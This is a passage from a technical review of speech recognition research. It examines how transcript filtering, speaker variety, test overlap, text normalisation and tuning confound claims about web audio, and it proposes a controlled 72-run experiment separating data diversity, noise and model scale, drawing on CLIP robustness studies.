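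Radford and colleagues, who saw no benefit in varied transcript quality, put much of their effort into removing bad transcripts. Some of their filters caught text that showed signs of being written by a program, such as a transcript entirely in capitals or without commas. After training an early model, they also ranked their data sources by error rate and size, inspected the worst by hand and removed those with missing or misaligned text.

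Ngo and colleagues measured the effect of such filters by training a 39-million-parameter model on differently filtered versions of their web audio and averaging the WER over 14 test sets.

| Transcripts removed | Hours left | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| None, apart from a language check | 2,010,000 | 37.2% |
| Mostly capitals or mostly lower case | 1,368,000 | 32.4% |
| Containing repeated lines | 1,208,000 | 22.7% |
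| Repeated lines, or mostly capitals | 1,140,000 | 21.9% |
| Repeated lines, mostly capitals or mostly lower case | 944,000 | 22.6% |
| Disagreeing with a machine transcript | 909,000 | 20.7% |

The last filter compares the text that came with the audio against a machine transcript and drops recordings or segments where the two differ too much. It removed more than half of the hours and lowered WER by 16.5 points, about eight times as much as a twentyfold increase in distinct hours did. At this scale, clean transcripts therefore mattered far more than quantity. The smallest model benefited most from filtering, so this advantage over quantity is probably smaller for large models.

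Carefully prepared public corpora gain less from filtering. In *On the Effects of Heterogeneous Data Sources on Speech-to-Text Foundation Models*, Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024) removed 15% of the 180,000 hours of training data for OWSM v3.1, mostly segments whose text differed greatly from an existing model's transcription. The average WER on nine English test sets stayed at 8.5%. Translation improved, which suggests that it was more sensitive to bad text.

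The removal did help with long recordings. OWSM joins neighbouring clips into longer training examples, but some clips in the middle have no transcript, so the model learns to skip stretches of speech. Tian and colleagues removed more segments, up to 45%, from the corpora where this was common. On long recordings made from GigaSpeech, WER fell from 17.8% to 13.9%, and deleted words fell from 9.3% to 3.7%. A developer who saw only the total WER might think the newer model coped better with difficult audio, when it was actually skipping less speech.

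Bad transcripts can also hurt on one test and hardly matter on another. Barely cleaned YODAS audio made Peng and colleagues' model fail on the short read sentences of Common Voice but did little harm on long web presentations, where WER was 5.0%, against 4.3% after cleaning. Someone who had tested only on Common Voice would have concluded that YouTube audio ruined the model. Stricter cleaning, which cut the cleaned audio from 166,000 to 43,000 hours, brought little further benefit. It raised WER on English Common Voice by 0.7 points, and it helped in some languages while hurting in others.

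Filters can remove difficult audio along with bad text, which may have happened when Tian and colleagues tested their filter on small models, one group of data at a time. Some filtering helped in 20 of the 33 trials. But removing the quarter of segments with the most disagreement raised WER from 21.1% to 22.5% on the AMI meetings and from 15.0% to 17.6% on telephone conversations. Some of that loss may come from having fewer examples, but one would also expect a loss if the filter discarded useful conversation.

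The best control is to prepare every source the same way. *ufakzeka-kulak* (Teke, 2026) describes a Turkish recogniser whose YouTube transcripts all went through one procedure. Whisper large-v3-turbo transcribed each segment. If the uploader's subtitle differed from this transcript by no more than 20% of words, Teke used the subtitle. Otherwise, he kept the Whisper transcript only if a second recogniser, from a different developer, agreed to within 10% of characters.

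The check kept 2,541 of the 3,428 clips in a separate set that people had transcribed. Whisper's WER was 12.5% on the kept clips and 16.3% on the full set. The procedure therefore improves the text, but partly by keeping clips that are easier for recognisers. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) deals with the same weakness differently. It found that Whisper sometimes invented text when transcribing crawled audio, so it combined Whisper's output with that of two other recognisers.

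Anyone comparing sources should report how many hours each filter removed from each source and how noisy the removed audio was. Splitting WER into substitutions, deletions and insertions also helps, because many deletions, or long repeated phrases, suggest a problem with the training text rather than an effect of noise.

### Speakers and accents

Web audio contains many more voices than most corpora, and training on more voices may help a model handle a new one even if all the recordings are clean. This effect falls under the variety claim, but it is easy to mistake for a benefit of noise in a comparison between web audio and a small clean corpus.

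Berrebbi and colleagues also used their LibriSpeech subsets for ordinary training with transcripts. Adding speakers lowered WER, but the gain shrank beyond about 185 speakers. Self-training levelled off sooner. Its WER fell by about five points when the number of transcribed speakers rose from 24 to 120, but by only another 0.2 points when it rose to 251.

Most of these figures come from single runs, and some are erratic. With 108 hours of pre-training audio, the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model had a WER of 47.4% with 260 speakers, 50.3% with 1,040 and 41.8% with 2,087. The number of speakers doesn't explain why the WER would rise and then fall, so differences of a few points in this experiment mean little.

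Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, asked the same question about unfamiliar accents. They fine-tuned MMS, a multilingual model, on speech in one accent and tested it on other accents. For English, the training speakers were American audiobook readers, and the test speakers had first languages such as Hindi, Arabic and Vietnamese. The table shows character error rates, averaged over three runs, for training sets of the same total length.

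| Language | Hours of training audio | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Spanish | 5 | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin | 2.5 | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

More speakers helped in all three languages even though each spoke for less time. The team also trained models on up to 40 hours of audio from a single American reader. With more hours, the error rate kept falling on other American speakers but stayed at about 20% on the non-native speakers.

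Adding accents helped surprisingly little. The team replaced up to four of 20 American speakers with Irish, British, Canadian and New Zealand speakers, one of each. The error rate on non-native speakers fell at first and then rose again. In Mandarin, adding regional accents brought no benefit. But a few native accents in 20 hours of read speech are a weak test of web audio, which may contain thousands of speakers with the same accents as the test speakers.

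These experiments suggest that the number of speakers matters most when there are few of them. LibriSpeech already has more than 2,000 training speakers, so having more speakers is unlikely to explain why models trained on web audio do better than models trained on all of LibriSpeech. The kinds of speakers might still explain it, because everyone in LibriSpeech was reading a book aloud.

An effect of speaker variety should appear on accented speech recorded in quiet rooms, and should not grow as the signal-to-noise ratio falls. To control for it, a tester can give each training set the same number of speakers and the same minutes per speaker. Web collections seldom label their speakers, but a tester can limit the hours from each channel as a rough substitute, or use software to group clips by voice.

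### Test overlap

A model has an unfair advantage on recordings that were in its training data. This is a particular risk with web audio, because several test sets consist of talks, videos or parliamentary debates that are also online. Radford and colleagues compared their training transcripts only with the test sets they thought most likely to overlap, mainly TED-LIUM.

Ngo and colleagues found their 286 overlapping transcripts by searching for any ten consecutive words that also appear in the TED-LIUM test. So few matches are reassuring, but the method can miss recordings whose captions contain errors. Suppose a caption gets each word wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that ten words in a row are right is

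(1 − p)¹⁰

which is 35% if one word in ten is wrong and 11% if one in five is. A whole talk contains so many runs of ten words that some will almost certainly survive. A single test sentence of 12 words would be found only about 15% of the time at the higher error rate, and a sentence of fewer than ten words would never be found.

Comparing the sound avoids this problem. An audio fingerprint is a compact code computed from a recording, so two copies can match even if their transcripts differ. Teke checked the training data against every development and test set by exact text, shared runs of words and fingerprint. The checks removed 432 of about a million training utterances, and 206 of these were clips from one Turkish corpus that matched by their audio. Comparing only text might have missed nearly half of the overlap.

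Teke also checked the Turkish test set MediaSpeech and removed two of its 2,513 clips because they matched the training audio. Nobody outside OpenAI can check for matches with the training audio of Whisper, which Teke used for comparison, so that audio may include some of the remaining clips.

Newer recognisers often include a large language model, which may have been trained on the text of the test transcripts. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) checked for benchmark sentences in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. The Pile contained the books behind 6,873 of the 11,126 LibriSpeech development and test sentences, and it contained at least 10,388 of 32,796 English Common Voice sentences.

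They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether the training text included 82 books containing LibriSpeech test sentences, then connected each model to the same speech encoder. At 6.9 billion parameters, the model trained on the books gave those sentences a higher probability, but this hardly affected its WER. On test-clean, WER fell from 3.94% to 3.50% on sentences from the books, but also from 3.96% to 3.61% on other sentences. On test-other, it rose slightly on sentences from the books. Text overlap alone therefore seems to lower WER by less than half a percentage point, though a larger language model might remember more.

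The sign of overlap is that a model does well on a public test set but not on new recordings of the same kind. The model may also reproduce mistakes in the official transcripts, as Lebryk and colleagues found on VoxPopuli. The surest control is to record a new test set. For West Frisian, a minority language in the Netherlands, *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) used 103 sentences from a storybook with no electronic version online and 100 that a native speaker wrote for the test. The 1.5 hours of recordings rule out overlap, but they cannot test the effect of noise because they were made in a quiet laboratory. A test of web audio also needs new recordings from noisy places.

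### Text style

Two models can recognise speech equally well and still score differently, because each takes its writing style from its training transcripts. Some of OWSM's training corpora had capitals and punctuation and others did not, so Tian and colleagues used a language model to restore the missing ones. The old and new versions of OWSM both had a WER of 2.5% on LibriSpeech test-clean when capitals and punctuation were ignored. When capitals and punctuation were counted, the old version's WER was 23.2% and the new version's was 7.8%.

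How testers standardise the texts can change WER more than most choices of training audio. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) reports an average WER of 21.83% on unaltered text. For the same transcripts, ignoring capitals and punctuation reduced it to 11.29%, and Whisper's fuller standardisation, with additions for German, reduced it to 10.16%.

Standardisation can also favour one model. Radford and colleagues wrote their software while inspecting Whisper's output, so they compared it with a program from another project. The two gave similar results on most test sets, but on the Wall Street Journal sentences and the Switchboard and CallHome telephone calls, theirs reduced Whisper's WER more than other models'. For instance, it treats "you're" and "you are" as the same, as well as "$68 million" and its spelled-out form. Some of Whisper's advantage on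 these three sets may therefore come from the scoring.

Whisper's standardisation converts numbers only in English, so in other languages a correctly recognised number can count as an error if its format differs from the reference. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, wrote a program that converts Polish numbers and scored several models with and without it. Whisper usually writes digits, but a prompt can make it spell numbers out, while NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 mostly spells them out without one. The table gives WER on the Polish part of VoxPopuli.

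| How the text was scored | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper, prompted to spell out numbers | Canary-1B-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official transcript with numbers in words | 7.85% | 7.52% | 7.95% |
| Official transcript with numbers in digits | 7.16% | 8.09% | 8.20% |
| Numbers converted in both texts | 6.97% | 7.23% | 7.51% |

Whisper's lead over Canary is 0.1 points in the first row, 1.0 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The prompt also makes Whisper appear more accurate in the first row, but once the numbers are converted, Whisper makes fewer errors without the prompt. On a small set of speeches from the Polish parliament, which contain many dates and sums of money, converting the numbers lowered Whisper's WER from 15.34% to 13.32%. Both differences are as large as some of the gains that developers attribute to better training audio.

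Standardisation can also distort the WER. In an example from Kacprzak and Fraś, someone says "one hundred, two, one, one". Whisper's English program turns the official transcript into the single number 10211, but turns a model's correct "100, 2, 1, 1" into four words, for a WER of 400%. In Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, Whisper's program removes vowel signs along with the punctuation, according to *What is lost in Normalization?* (2024). Words that differ only in those signs then become identical, so some real errors are not counted.

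A difference in transcription style produces errors mostly on numbers, contractions and compound words, and its effect usually shrinks when models are compared on character errors instead of word errors. In MediaSpeech, the official transcripts join compound numbers into one word. Teke's recogniser had a word error rate of 10.4% there, but a character error rate of 4.2% with spaces removed. Testers can control for style by converting all training transcripts to one style, scoring every model with at least two standardisation programs, and checking whether the ranking stays the same on sentences without numbers.

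### Clip length, language modelling and tuning

In experiments by Ngo and colleagues and by Google, some of the advantage of web audio came from the length of the recordings rather than from noise. The decoding procedure can also change error rates. Radford and colleagues lowered Whisper's average WER on long recordings from 11.0% to 10.0% without retraining, through changes such as considering several possible transcripts at once and using the text of the previous stretch of audio. A fair comparison trains every model on clips of similar length and uses the same decoding settings.

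A model that has learned which words usually follow each other can guess words that noise has hidden, and this can look like robustness to noise. Teke's recogniser has two output stages on the same encoder, one that uses the preceding text and a simpler one that does not. On Turkish FLEURS development recordings, the first had a word error rate of 10.7% and the second 13.1%, although both learned from the same audio. A tester can control for this effect by giving each model the same output stage and similar amounts of training text on similar subjects. Testing on sentences whose words are hard to predict can detect it.

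Finally, developers usually spend more effort tuning the model they hope will win. Ngo and colleagues did no tuning for their main models and suspect this is one reason their largest ones fell behind Whisper. Identical settings can also make a comparison unfair, because small training sets often need stronger measures against memorisation. When pre-training the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model, Berrebbi and colleagues randomly switched off four times as many connections with 108 hours of audio as with 860.

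Tuning can make a model more robust without any new audio. When Teke randomly varied the loudness of training clips, WER on very quiet recordings fell by 1.7 points, while WER at normal loudness stayed the same. He ran the baseline with three random seeds, which gave 16.1%, 15.8% and 16.0%, and accepted a change only if it passed rules he had fixed beforehand. He then scored the test sets once. Researchers comparing training audio should give each source the same number of tuning trials on development recordings, then run the chosen settings with several seeds.

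## Designing an experiment that separates data diversity from model scale

No speech experiment so far has varied the diversity of the audio, its noise and the size of the model separately. Image researchers faced a similar question about CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, and their experiments are a good starting point for speech.

### How image researchers looked for the cause of CLIP's robustness

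OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It learns to match captions to pictures, and it classifies a new picture by choosing the best-fitting phrase from a list such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". Most classifiers trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while the CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP differs from those classifiers in several ways at once, much as Whisper differs from wav2vec 2.0.

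In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the phrases used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which rewards the model for pairing each image with its own caption. Earlier work on effective robustness had ruled out the number of images.

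To test the effect of captions, the team needed pictures with both captions and category labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so they traced 463,622 of the 1.2 million training pictures back to the site and recovered their titles, descriptions and tags to use as captions. They then trained two models with the same image network, one on the captions and one on the labels. Both models followed the same line of expected accuracy, and neither was nearly as robust as CLIP.

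They then did the reverse, keeping a varied set of pictures and discarding most of the text. They started with 14.8 million captioned pictures from YFCC, on which CLIP training does produce a more robust model. They trained a network on the pictures alone, then labelled 11% of them by searching the captions for category names and trained a classifier on the labelled pictures. Its average accuracy on the harder tests was 18.8%, against 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions, and its effective robustness was similar.

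The remaining two possible causes, the test phrases and the contrastive training method, also failed to explain CLIP's robustness. In over a hundred experiments, changing the test phrases raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, which mixing in random guesses would also do. Models trained on ImageNet with other contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the kind of training images almost entirely determines CLIP's robustness.

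Captions and the contrastive loss made no difference when the pictures stayed the same, but the evidence that diversity mattered is weaker. The team compared only two kinds of pictures and credited the "more diverse" ones without varying diversity itself. They also used ImageNet as the only reference set, and most of YFCC's advantage vanished when Shi and colleagues added a second reference set.

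### Mixing sources and removing a style

Nguyen and colleagues extended the comparison to six sources of 5 to 15 million pictures each, training the same CLIP design on each source. Models trained on pictures from Shutterstock, a stock-photo site, did best on sketches. Models trained on Reddit pictures had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects against unusual backgrounds. The team also explained mathematically why training on a mix of two sources gave a level of robustness between those from training on each source alone.

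Their model is a simplified problem with two categories. Each dataset has a direction, θ, that separates the categories, and a model trained on the dataset learns roughly that direction. Suppose we plot accuracy on a harder test against accuracy on the reference test, after a transformation similar to the logit. The models trained on one dataset then lie on a line with the slope

slope = (cos(θ₂, θ) × ρ₂) / (cos(θ₁, θ) × ρ₁)

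Here θ is the direction of the training data, θ₁ and θ₂ are the directions of the reference test and the harder test, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how easy the two tests are. The number of training examples affects both accuracies equally and cancels out, which would explain why more data of the same kind moves a model along its line but not above it. The direction of two pooled datasets is the weighted average of their directions, so the slope falls between the two original slopes.

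The theorem is about effective robustness, not average accuracy. A mixture can do worse than each test's best source and still have the highest average accuracy across the tests. This may be why a mixture of Norwegian radio and debates beat either source alone on unfamiliar speech.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP recognizes sketches well because its web training data contains near-copies of the test pictures. They removed 8.3 million of about 200 million training pictures because these resembled the test sketches more closely than any ImageNet picture did. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same score on the reference test would have had about 14%, so near-copies were not the main cause of CLIP's advantage.

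But pictures in the same style remained. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, and found that at least 6.4% of the pictures left by the earlier study were renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million photographs, and again after replacing 13 million of them with renditions. Accuracy rose from 17.8% to 40.8% on renditions and fell only from 39.7% to 39.0% on photographs. CLIP trained on a random 57 million web pictures, of which between 8% and 14% were renditions, did almost as well on renditions, at 39.6%.

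Much of the benefit of web pictures therefore came from training on the same style of picture as the test. The same could be true of web audio. A model may do well on meetings because its training data included thousands of meetings, rather than because varied data taught it to handle unfamiliar audio. The difference determines how the model will perform on kinds of audio that the web collection lacks.

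### Why to replace audio instead of adding it

A gain from adding web audio could come from the extra hours alone. When Whisper was trained on a few thousand hours of audio, each doubling of the data removed about 31% of its errors. A tester who adds 3,000 hours of web audio to 3,000 hours of audiobooks could therefore see a similar gain even if variety had no effect. Replacing half of the audiobooks with web audio avoids this problem by keeping the total at 3,000 hours.

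Another problem with adding data is that its effect depends on the starting dataset. In the 2024 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer added renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Two teams that add 1,000 hours of web audio to collections of different sizes could therefore correctly report very different benefits.

Quantity and variety of data are easy to confound, even in a careful study. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), Feuer, Joshi and colleagues trained over 25 image models, changing one part of the training at a time. Average accuracy on harder tests rose from 42% with about 120,000 pictures to 51% with twice as many and 66% with ten times as many, and they concluded that increasing quantity is the most reliable way to improve robustness. But each larger set also included pictures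 from new sources, so variety may explain part of the gain. A model trained on about as many pictures as the largest set, all from ImageNet, reached only 51%, but it had to learn 1,000 categories instead of 100, so that comparison isn't exact either.

In practice, developers add audio to what they already have, so an experiment that replaces one kind of audio with another is less informative about what they do. Training with two amounts of audio helps because it shows how many extra hours of audiobooks would bring the same gain as switching to web audio.

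### A design with 72 training runs

The design has four training sets, which cross the variety of the speech with the noise in the recording.

| Training set | Speech | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | Books read aloud | Clear |
| Noisy audiobooks | The same recordings | Real background sound and room responses, added by software to half of the clips |
| Clear web | Varied speech from a video platform | Clear |
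| Noisy web | Varied speech from the same channels | Natural noise in half of the clips |

The tester trains a model on each set at three sizes (39, 74 and 244 million parameters) and with two amounts of audio (3,000 and 14,000 distinct hours). Each combination needs three runs with different random seeds, which set the model's starting parameters and the order of the clips, for a total of 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 runs. The sizes match Whisper's and OLMoASR's three smallest, so the tester can use published code and compare the results with published scores.

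Comparing models trained on clear web audio with models trained on clean audiobooks tests the variety claim, because both sets are clear. Comparing noisy with clear web audio tests the noise claim on natural noise, and comparing noisy with clean audiobooks tests it on simulated noise. The comparison between noisy web audio and noisy audiobooks shows whether real recordings improve a model in ways that added noise cannot, given equal hours of training audio. If size matters more than data, the four models of each size should perform similarly, and the 244-million-parameter models should do far better than the small ones on every test set.

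The experiment has to test every model size with every amount of data because the effect of one may depend on the other. Feuer and colleagues found that more parameters made image models more robust, but that the benefit was limited with little data and could reverse with their smallest training sets. Whisper's errors fell steeply between about 3,000 and 14,000 hours of training audio, so this range also allows a fair comparison between the effects of quantity and variety.

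Every run should process the same total of 84,000 hours of audio, which takes 28 passes through a small set or six through a large one. Together, the 24 runs at each model size process about 2 million hours, slightly less than Ngo and colleagues used for a single OLMoASR model. The whole design therefore needs about as much computing as training OLMoASR's three smallest models once. A pilot run should check that 84,000 hours is enough for errors to level off, because that team's shortest comparison of web and academic audio used 113,000. If it isn't enough, the total has to rise for every run.

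A team with a small budget can keep all four training sets and all three seeds, and drop the 14,000-hour sets and the middle model size. That leaves 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 runs. At a total of 30,000 hours each, they need about a seventh of the full design's computing, if computing grows in proportion to parameters and hours. This version can still compare the effect of a sixfold increase in model size with that of a change in data, but it can't estimate how many extra hours of audio would match the benefit of variety. A 12-run version at 74 million parameters tests variety and noise but not scale. Both versions keep all three seeds because a gap of a point or two between single runs may be luck.

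### Choosing the audio

LibriSpeech has too few hours, so the audiobooks have to come from a larger LibriVox collection, such as the one that makes up most of OWSM's English audio. The tester needs to remove every reader and book that appears in the LibriSpeech test sets, which also come from LibriVox.

Ngo and colleagues published a list of the three million hours of web speech they collected, and they recommend using it only for academic research. Sampling from this full pool is better than sampling from their filtered set, because the filters may have removed some of the noisiest speech. Experimenters should download the audio once and store it, because links break. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues downloaded a web collection of about 400 million pictures for their 2023 study, only 377 million were still available.

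The next task is to sort clips into clear and noisy, and the 2024 image study offers a strict method. The team labelled 19,000 pictures by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on 13,000 of them. They then set a threshold at which 98% of the pictures a classifier accepted were correct. This classed 28% of the collection as photographs, 8% as renditions and 64% as ambiguous, and they discarded the ambiguous pictures. For speech, people could listen to several thousand clips and label them as clear, noisy or ambiguous. The noisy half of the largest web set needs only 7,000 hours, so a tester can discard nearly all of a pool of two million hours.

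Clear clips are likely to come from people with good microphones and rehearsed scripts, and noisy ones from people talking in the street. If the tester puts the clearest clips in one set and the noisiest in another, the sets will differ in speaking style as well as noise. Taking clear and noisy clips from the same channels reduces this problem but can't remove it entirely, because people talk differently outdoors.

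The noisy audiobooks need a wide range of background sounds, at levels similar to those in the noisy web clips. The stretches without speech in the same web videos are a good source, because they would give both noisy sets the same kinds of sound. Only half of the clips get noise, because models can fail on clean speech when every training example has added echo. Baranger and Maison used the same noise segments at the same levels across their training sets, so that only the type of noise differed. Similarly, each audiobook clip should keep its noise segment and level in the runs at all three sizes.

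The web clips differ from the audiobooks in both their speech and how noise entered the recording. A fifth set, made by adding the same background sounds to clear web speech, would separate these two differences. Training on it at one model size and one amount of data would take three extra runs.

### One recogniser for all the transcripts

The simplest way to give all the training sets transcripts of similar quality and style is to transcribe all the audio with one existing recogniser and train every model on its output.

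But the recogniser may also pass on its own strengths. Nguyen and colleagues proved, for their simplified problem, that if a robust model chooses which examples to keep, a new model trained on those examples is more robust than one trained on everything, though no more robust than the model that chose them. Relabelling differs from filtering, but it carries a similar risk. Whisper probably learned from a great deal of web video, so it may transcribe web speech better than parliamentary speech. Web audio would then look more useful than it is when paired with its original captions. A recogniser trained mainly on audiobooks would have the opposite bias.

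The recogniser will also make more mistakes on noisy web clips than on clear ones, while the noisy audiobooks can reuse transcripts made before the noise was added. A difference in results between the two noisy sets could therefore come from the transcripts.

Three checks can show how serious these problems are:

- People transcribe about five hours from each training set, and the tester reports the recogniser's WER on each.
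- A second recogniser with different training data relabels everything for one size and one amount, which takes 12 more runs. If the four sets finish in the same order, the choice of recogniser is unlikely to explain the result.
- One model trains on the audiobooks with their original text and another on the same audiobooks with machine transcripts. *Methods to Increase the Amount of Data for Speech Recognition* (2025) describes such a pair of models, trained on Armenian audiobooks to check that the source was reliable.

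If the transcripts of the noisy web clips are much worse, the tester can also relabel the audiobooks by running a recogniser on their noisy versions, so that both sets contain the mistakes a recogniser makes in noise.

### Speakers, clip lengths and tuning

Every set should have the same number of speakers, with equal time from each speaker within a set. With 2,000 speakers, that is 7 hours per speaker in the large sets and 1.5 hours in the small ones. The same limits can apply to channels in the web sets. This removes some of web audio's variety, so any remaining advantage must come from the kinds of speakers, settings and styles, not from their number.

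The small sets should be samples of the large ones, with the same speakers and the same proportions of each kind of audio. *Exploring the Scale and Diversity of Speech Anti-spoofing Datasets* (2026), a study of systems that detect fake speech, describes using this approach to train on random samples of 1% to 100% of each dataset, all containing the same methods of generating fakes, so that only the amount of data changed. Shrinking a set by dropping speakers would also reduce its variety.

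Random seeds should change the data as well as the model. Yong and colleagues trained three models for each condition, using different random subsets of speakers where they had enough. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 5.8 points for five Mandarin speakers, compared with 0.3 for five American speakers. If each seed in this experiment also draws its own speakers, the spread between runs will show how much the result depends on which speakers were sampled.

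Every set should have the same distribution of clip lengths, because part of the apparent benefit of web audio in earlier experiments came from longer recordings. The tester can cut all the audio into pieces of up to 30 seconds, the length Whisper processes, and choose clips so that each set has the same share of short and long ones.

Each combination of training set and amount of data should get a fixed eight trials to tune learning rate and regularisation on the smallest model, which makes 64 trials. If each trial runs for a fifth of the full length, together they use about as much compute as 13 full runs at that size. All the trials should use the same development recordings, with equal shares of audiobooks, clear web speech and noisy web speech. Tuning each model only on its own kind of audio would favour settings that make the audiobook models more specialised. The best settings may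 change with model size, so a few trials at 244 million parameters are also worthwhile. Masking parts of the spectrogram may be necessary when a model repeats 3,000 hours of audio 28 times, but then it should be used with all four training sets.

The tester also has to decide in advance which checkpoint to score. Feuer and colleagues tested their models at intervals and reported each model's best average on the harder tests, which means they used the test data to select checkpoints. Scoring the final checkpoint of every run avoids this. Because robustness can fall late in training even while accuracy on familiar audio keeps improving, the tester should also save checkpoints at the same steps in each run and publish their scores.

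### Parliamentary audio and mixing proportions

Parliamentary speech makes a useful extra set because it has clear sound and varied speakers. Most of VoxPopuli has no transcripts, but relabelling supplies them. A parliament has only hundreds of members, so it is sensible to limit this set to 3,000 hours. Training on it at all three model sizes adds nine runs. If these models do about as well as those trained on clear web speech, the varied topics and informal styles of the web matter less than its mixture of voices and accents.

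To test whether a little web audio is enough, the tester trains 74-million-parameter models on 3,000 hours of audio, replacing 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the clean audiobooks with noisy web audio. The 0% and 100% runs already exist, so these mixtures add 12 runs, for a total of 93. The 10% mixture matters because about a tenth of OWSM's academic data was already web audio, and that data came close to matching web data in OLMoASR's longest comparison.

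The image studies give two different predictions for the series. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that effective robustness will change smoothly across it. The 2024 study found the best average over photographs and renditions somewhere in the middle, at every dataset size it tried. The best share of renditions is 25% to 50% according to its text but 50% to 75% according to a figure caption, so the exact proportion is uncertain. For speech developers, the most useful result would be a sharp gain from the first 10%.

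Averaging the outputs of models trained on separate sources can estimate the results of other mixtures with less compute. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged outputs with equal weights, the result followed the same line as a single model trained on an equal mixture, and the same approach predicted mixtures of three sources. A speech version would average the probabilities that two recognisers give to each next piece of text. The evidence comes only from image models, but the 12 mixture runs would test whether the method works for speech.

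### Choosing the tests before training

The tests should measure how well a model handles unfamiliar audio, so entire sources have to be kept out of the training data. Holding out random clips isn't enough. In a German case study, *Robustness of end-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Models* (2021), models did reasonably well on random splits of their own data, but their word error rates rose so much on other datasets that most of the models were no longer useful.

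The image studies showed that removing the test recordings from the training data is not enough. The tester should also pick at least one kind of audio, such as telephone calls, and remove everything like it from all the training sets. A classifier can find telephone speech by its narrow range of frequencies. Testing on the removed kind of audio then shows whether variety helps with audio unlike anything in the training sets, while the other tests show whether it helps with conditions that web audio probably contains.

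The table gives a suite of moderate size.

| Test | What it measures | What to keep out of training |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | Clean read speech, as the reference set | Its readers and books |
| CHiME-6 | Conversation at home with distant microphones | The corpus itself |
| AMI, distant microphone | Meetings in a room | The corpus itself |
| CORAAL | Interviews in African American English | The corpus itself |
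| CallHome | Telephone conversations | All telephone speech |
| New recordings in noisy places | Natural noise that no model can have trained on | Nothing, since the tester makes them afterwards |
| Clean recordings with added noise | The effect of noise level alone | The noise clips used in the test |

The added-noise test needs the most care. *Influence of Clean Speech Characteristics on Speech Enhancement Performance* (2025), a study of software that removes noise from speech, has a good design to follow. It mixes each of 1,600 clean clips with the same four two-second noise recordings, from a bus, a café, a pedestrian area and a street, at SNRs of −5, 5 and 15 dB. Each clip has 12 noisy versions, for a total of 19,200, and no clip is harder than another because it was given different noise. A smaller test with 600 ten-second clips would have 7,200 noisy versions, or 20 hours of audio.

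The clean clips should not come from audiobooks, which would favour two of the four training sets. Half could be read sentences and half conversation, because added noise can reduce accuracy far more on conversation than on read speech. The noise should also be absent from the training data. Narayanan and colleagues built their 2018 noisy tests from noise segments and room settings that they had not used in training. Repeating the test with noises from training would show how much the noisy audiobook models had learned about particular sounds rather than noise in general.

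The suite includes both added and natural noise because each resembles one of the training sets. The added-noise test is closer to the noisy audiobooks, and the recordings made in noisy places are closer to the noisy web clips. Better results on both kinds of test are much stronger evidence that a training set improves robustness than better results only on the test it resembles.

One clean set is enough to show whether a gain in robustness came with a loss of ordinary accuracy. Calculating effective robustness also requires a second reference set, made from a few hours of held-out clear web speech. Shi and colleagues labelled their web reference sets automatically and still got reasonable results, but human transcripts are safer for speech, because a recogniser's transcripts would favour models that had learned from that recogniser.

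The experimenters should write down all of these choices before the first run, along with the text standardisation, the checkpoint to score and the single average that will decide the main comparison. The best training set may differ between tests, so someone who chose the tests after seeing the scores could make a case for more than one training set.

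## Analysing the results and reaching a verdict

When the runs finish, the tester has a word error rate (WER) for each of the 72 models on every test set. These scores depend partly on which speakers are in the test sets and which random seeds were used in training. The tester has to measure how much each affects the scores before estimating what diversity or size contributed.

### Luck in the test recordings

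The usual tool is the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary with other test recordings by repeatedly drawing new test sets from the old one. M. Bisani and H. Ney described its use for speech recognition in 2004, and RWTH Aachen's *BootLog* is a free program that carries it out. In the paired version, the tester scores models A and B on the same draws and computes the difference each time:

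ΔW = Σ (e_B − e_A) / Σ m

Here e_A and e_B are the two models' errors on a recording, m is its number of words, and the sums run over the recordings drawn. Pairing helps because a hard recording usually raises both models' errors, and much of that effect cancels in the difference. After a thousand or more draws, the middle 95% of the values form a 95% confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the choice of recordings is unlikely to explain the difference.

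The tester also has to decide what unit to draw. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, draw whole blocks, such as everything one person says in a meeting. Drawing single words would treat each one as separate evidence, although one burst of noise can cause errors throughout a sentence. Drawing recordings is better, but errors in recordings of the same speaker still tend to be correlated.

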